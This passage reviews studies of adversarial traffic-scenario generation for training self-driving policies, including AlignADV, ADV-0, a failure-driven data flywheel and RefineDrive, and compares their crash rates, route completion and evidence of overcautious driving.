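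### Escapable attacks against all attacks

AlignADV, a system by Mei and colleagues, comes closest to testing the worry. They rebuilt 480 nine-second Waymo scenes in a simulator and kept 98 of them for testing. In each scene, a traffic model proposes 32 paths for the attacker. A path counts as escapable if a rule-based driver that knows every vehicle's future movements avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. Fine-tuning the traffic model to prefer escapable paths cut the number of inescapable ones from 606 (3.95%) to 20 (0.13%).

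The comparison method, CAT, looks for the path most likely to hit the car and doesn't check whether the car could escape. The table shows how policies drove after training in each kind of traffic.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
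| All attacks (CAT) | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Escapable attacks | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |

Training on escapable attacks gave the best result in every column, but the margin over CAT was small. In normal traffic, the margin was 1.16 percentage points, or about one crash in 98 scenes, and the crash rate varied by more than that between training runs. Training on all attacks also beat training on recorded traffic alone, even on route completion, which should have fallen if the policy had become overcautious.

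This is a mild test of the worry, because only about 4% of the proposed paths were inescapable. The share may have been higher among the attacks CAT selected, since it picks the most dangerous path. Mei and colleagues also report that with escapable attacks, the crash rate fell below 16% after 27% less training. But CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so it only just passed that threshold near the end of training. A slightly higher threshold could have given a very different saving.

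Choosing which scenes to practise made a bigger difference. When AlignADV favoured scenes where it predicted the current policy would fail, the crash rate in normal traffic fell from 14.79% to 11.80%.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduces an attacker called SAGE, provides better evidence of overcaution. In normal traffic, policies trained against SAGE completed 77% of their routes at an average speed of 9.27, while those trained against CAT completed 67% at 7.21. The slower policies were no safer, with collision rates of 18% for CAT and 16% for SAGE. These results are consistent with overcaution, but they don't show whether training against CAT made policies slower or training against SAGE made them faster. In the AlignADV experiment, policies trained against CAT completed more of their routes than policies trained without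 attacks.

Near misses avoid the problem, because the car escaped. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training on simulation data that better combines near misses with failures improved safety performance by 90%. The work included tests at the university's track.

### ADV-0: an attacker that lowers the driver's total reward

ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains the attacker and the driver in turns so that the attacker adapts as the driver's weaknesses change. It has no rule for deciding whether a failure is the car's fault, and it doesn't check whether the car could have avoided the failure.

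The driver's reward covers progress and speed as well as safety, and the attacker tries to minimise the total. For each scene, a traffic model proposes several attacker paths. ADV-0 estimates the driver's reward, J, for each one by comparing it with the driver's recent paths in the same scene, because simulating every response would take too long. It then selects a path with probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), so a lower τ favours harsh attacks more strongly. A path whose estimated J is 0.2 lower than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be selected when τ is 0.1, but only 1.04 times as likely when τ is 5.

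The attacker learns from pairs of these paths. In each pair, training makes the path with the lower estimated reward for the driver more likely relative to the other. Unlike AED's preference model, this method ranks paths without considering fault, so it can put an unavoidable crash first. A penalty for departing from the original traffic model keeps the attacker's driving from becoming too strange.

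The results below are averages over six training algorithms, with five runs of each.

| Test traffic | Crash rate after training on recorded traffic | After CAT | After ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

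ADV-0's driving policies crashed 22% to 30% less often than policies trained on recorded traffic when tested on the three kinds of attack that ADV-0's training had not included. ADV-0's policies even did better against CAT than policies that had been trained against it.

The retrained policies didn't reduce crashes by driving slowly. In recorded traffic, route completion rose from 69.2% to 74.2%. Avoiding crashes explains some of the increase, since a crash can cut a trip short. But the crash rate fell by only 5 points, and a car that crashes has usually covered part of its route already, so the other trips probably went further too.

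When τ was close to zero, ADV-0 almost always used the worst available attack, and the drivers learned less well. The study suggests that the attacker overwhelmed them early in training. A moderate τ worked best, which may be why ADV-0 can do without a fault rule, since most of its attacks leave the driver something to learn.

Because the attacker tries to lower the car's total reward, it also finds failures other than crashes, such as stalling at an intersection or straying from the intended path. A search that counts only collisions would miss these. But a car can also lose reward without being at fault, for example by waiting behind a vehicle that blocks the junction.

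Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue against this kind of objective because an attacker that opposes everything the driver is rewarded for may focus on harm that has little to do with safety. Their own attacker is rewarded only for safety-critical failures, but it tampers with what the car perceives, so their results don't show whether the argument holds when the attacker controls traffic instead.

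ADV-0 also improved two existing planners. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both completed more of their routes, although efficiency fell somewhat, according to the study.

The study also proves a lower limit on the driver's reward in real traffic. The limit is the reward under attack minus

γ·V·√2 / (1 − γ) · √K,

where V is the highest possible value, γ is the discount factor and K measures how far the attacker's behaviour departs from the original traffic model. With γ at 0.99, the subtracted term is 140·V·√K. The guaranteed reward is then positive only if K is below about 0.00005, which means an attacker almost identical to ordinary traffic. The evidence that ADV-0 helps is in the experiments.

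### Paired scenes with and without the pedestrian

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) test for overcaution directly in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. In their main task, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, as the girl in Santa Monica did. Each target scene has a control scene with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A car that has learned to respond to pedestrians, rather than simply to stop, should drive on in the control scene.

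They built the scenes from real camera recordings and required every one to be escapable. A car that has slowed to 4 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and stops 1 m short of the pedestrian needs to brake at

8 / (4d − 3) m/s²,

where d is the time to collision when the pedestrian appears. The hardest scenes have d = 1.1 seconds and need 5.7 m/s², and the easiest have d = 2 seconds and need 1.6 m/s². An expert program demonstrates the right response: slow down before the parked vehicle, then brake if someone appears. The models learn to copy it, and after each round the system generates more scenes at the difficulty levels where they still fail.

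Luo and colleagues retrained AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which build on models trained on images and text, and LAW, a more conventional planner. The table compares the original models with the final ones in 163 pairs of test scenes. Safe passage means the car got past the pedestrian's crossing point without a collision or other event that ended the run.

| Model | Pedestrian collisions | Safe passage | Progress, pedestrian present | Progress, no pedestrian |
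|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 35.6% → 12.3% | 59.5% → 78.5% | 82.7% → 87.3% | 94.8% → 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 43.6% → 4.9% | 15.3% → 85.9% | 62.0% → 89.1% | 74.7% → 95.4% |
| LAW | 0% → 1.8% | 0% → 42.3% | 4.0% → 74.4% | 4.1% → 96.2% |

The original LAW never collided because it hardly moved. After retraining, it collided a few times but was far more useful, so a tester counting only collisions would have judged it worse.

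Control progress fell only for AutoVLA, by 3.3 points. AutoVLA also got much worse after the first stage of retraining, in which it learned from the expert's drives, and hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of scenes. A second stage, in which the model's own driving determined what it saw next, reversed the decline. Luo and colleagues report a gain in safe passage of 55.8 percentage points, measured from the low point after the first stage. Compared with the original model, the gain is 19 points.

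In a separate test of single plans, ReCogDrive's control progress fell from 88.4% to 73.3% after the first stage, although its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 0.1%. A car can make much less progress without braking hard enough to be counted by such a measure, so testers need to report progress as well.

The most informative experiment removed the control scenes from ReCogDrive's training. The share of target scenes without a predicted collision rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but progress in the control scenes fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, and the model braked less in response to the pedestrian than before. It had apparently learned to slow down sharply for a parked vehicle, whether or not anyone was behind it.

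The car could have avoided a crash in every training scene in that experiment, so crashes wrongly blamed on the car can't explain the overcaution. The model lacked examples where the same danger sign appeared but no danger followed. Even a perfect rule for assigning fault would not have added those examples, so filtering out useless crashes is only part of the remedy.

In the control scenes, the expert slows to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) beside the parked vehicle even when nobody is there. If that is too slow for the street, these scenes won't reveal the same fault in a model that copies the expert.

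Luo and colleagues also drove ReCogDrive on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the model from the first stage in four, and the final model in two, although the final model had done best in simulation. With so few trials, two equally good models would show a gap at least as wide as one against four about a fifth of the time by chance. Even so, the track results are a reason not to rank repairs by simulation alone.

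### RefineDrive: learning only from blameworthy failures

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, retrain a driving model on two kinds of failure: collisions that are its fault under a quick rule like nuPlan's, and departures from the drivable area. They run the model on its training scenes and, for each failure, search a bank of human driving paths for a safe path close to the failed one. They argue that a small correction leaves the sound parts of the plan alone, whereas copying what the human driver did could change far more than necessary.

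The model learns to name the failure and produce the correction, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P.

F is 1 for a path that meets the safety conditions and 0 otherwise, S is a safety margin from 0 to 1, and P is progress from 0 to 1. An unsafe path can't score more than 1, and a safe one always scores at least 2. Among safe paths, a more cautious one can score higher even if it makes less progress. A path with a perfect margin and no progress scores 2.5, while one with full progress and a margin of 0.4 scores 2.45.

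The model's progress score rose from 81.1 to 87.2, so it didn't become slower in practice. Its overall score rose from 87.7 to 91.7, and its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 95.8 to 98.2. The original model had few at-fault collisions left to correct, and the score for avoiding them rose only from 98.6 to 98.7. The safety gain therefore came almost entirely from staying on the road.

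In the test, the model also produces a single four-second plan for each scene. Better results may therefore not mean safer driving, since AutoVLA's single plans improved while its continuous driving in the pedestrian scenes got worse. Sun and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on all collisions regardless of fault, so their results can't show how much the fault rule contributed.

### The missing comparisons

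None of these studies compares retraining on effective failures with retraining on all crashes. AlignADV compares escapable attacks with all attacks, including those the car survived, and the two sets differed in about 4% of their paths.

No study here compares varied failures with repetitive ones either. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than STARS, generates varied collisions by choosing the moment of impact and working backwards. It reports collision rates 20% lower after training on these collisions than after training with earlier methods. CAT, one of those methods, always produced six identical paths when asked for six attacks on a scene. But the methods also differ in how they attack, so variety may not explain the lower collision rates.

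Luo and colleagues, however, found that an even spread of severity, which the entropy score for CARS rewards, made a worse training set than examples concentrated on the difficulty levels ReCogDrive still failed. With equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive avoided a predicted collision in 69.1% of scenes with the even spread and 75.1% with the concentrated examples. All these scenes were the same accident type, so the result doesn't show whether training on different kinds of failure helps.

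A proper experiment would start with one tested policy and a large pool of its crashes, labelled for fault by replay and for cause by engineers. STRIVE's crashes would work well for testing the effect of fault, because a reference driver could avoid only about 30 of the 411. One copy of the policy would retrain on those 30 alone and another on all 411, with the same number of training steps and the same share of ordinary driving. Any difference between the copies would then come from the unavoidable crashes. If each copy instead trained on 30 crashes, the second would get only two or three avoidable ones, and the experiment could not separate the harm done by unavoidable crashes from the effect of having fewer avoidable ones.

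A test of variety would use training sets with the same number of effective failures, drawn from one cause in some sets and from many in others. The share of attack scenes also needs to be the same in every set, because changing it can affect collision rates. In the *RiskStage* experiments, which varied the share from 0% to 100%, adding attack scenes could lower collision rates even on ordinary scenes.

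The retrained policies would then drive against attackers they had not trained against, in ordinary traffic, and in control scenes without the danger. The fault rule that scores these tests should differ from the one that selected the training crashes. Detecting a difference as small as AlignADV's (15.95% against 14.79%) would take about 15,000 independent scenes for each policy, or fewer if both drive the same scenes. It would also take several retraining runs to separate the effect of the crashes from random variation in training.
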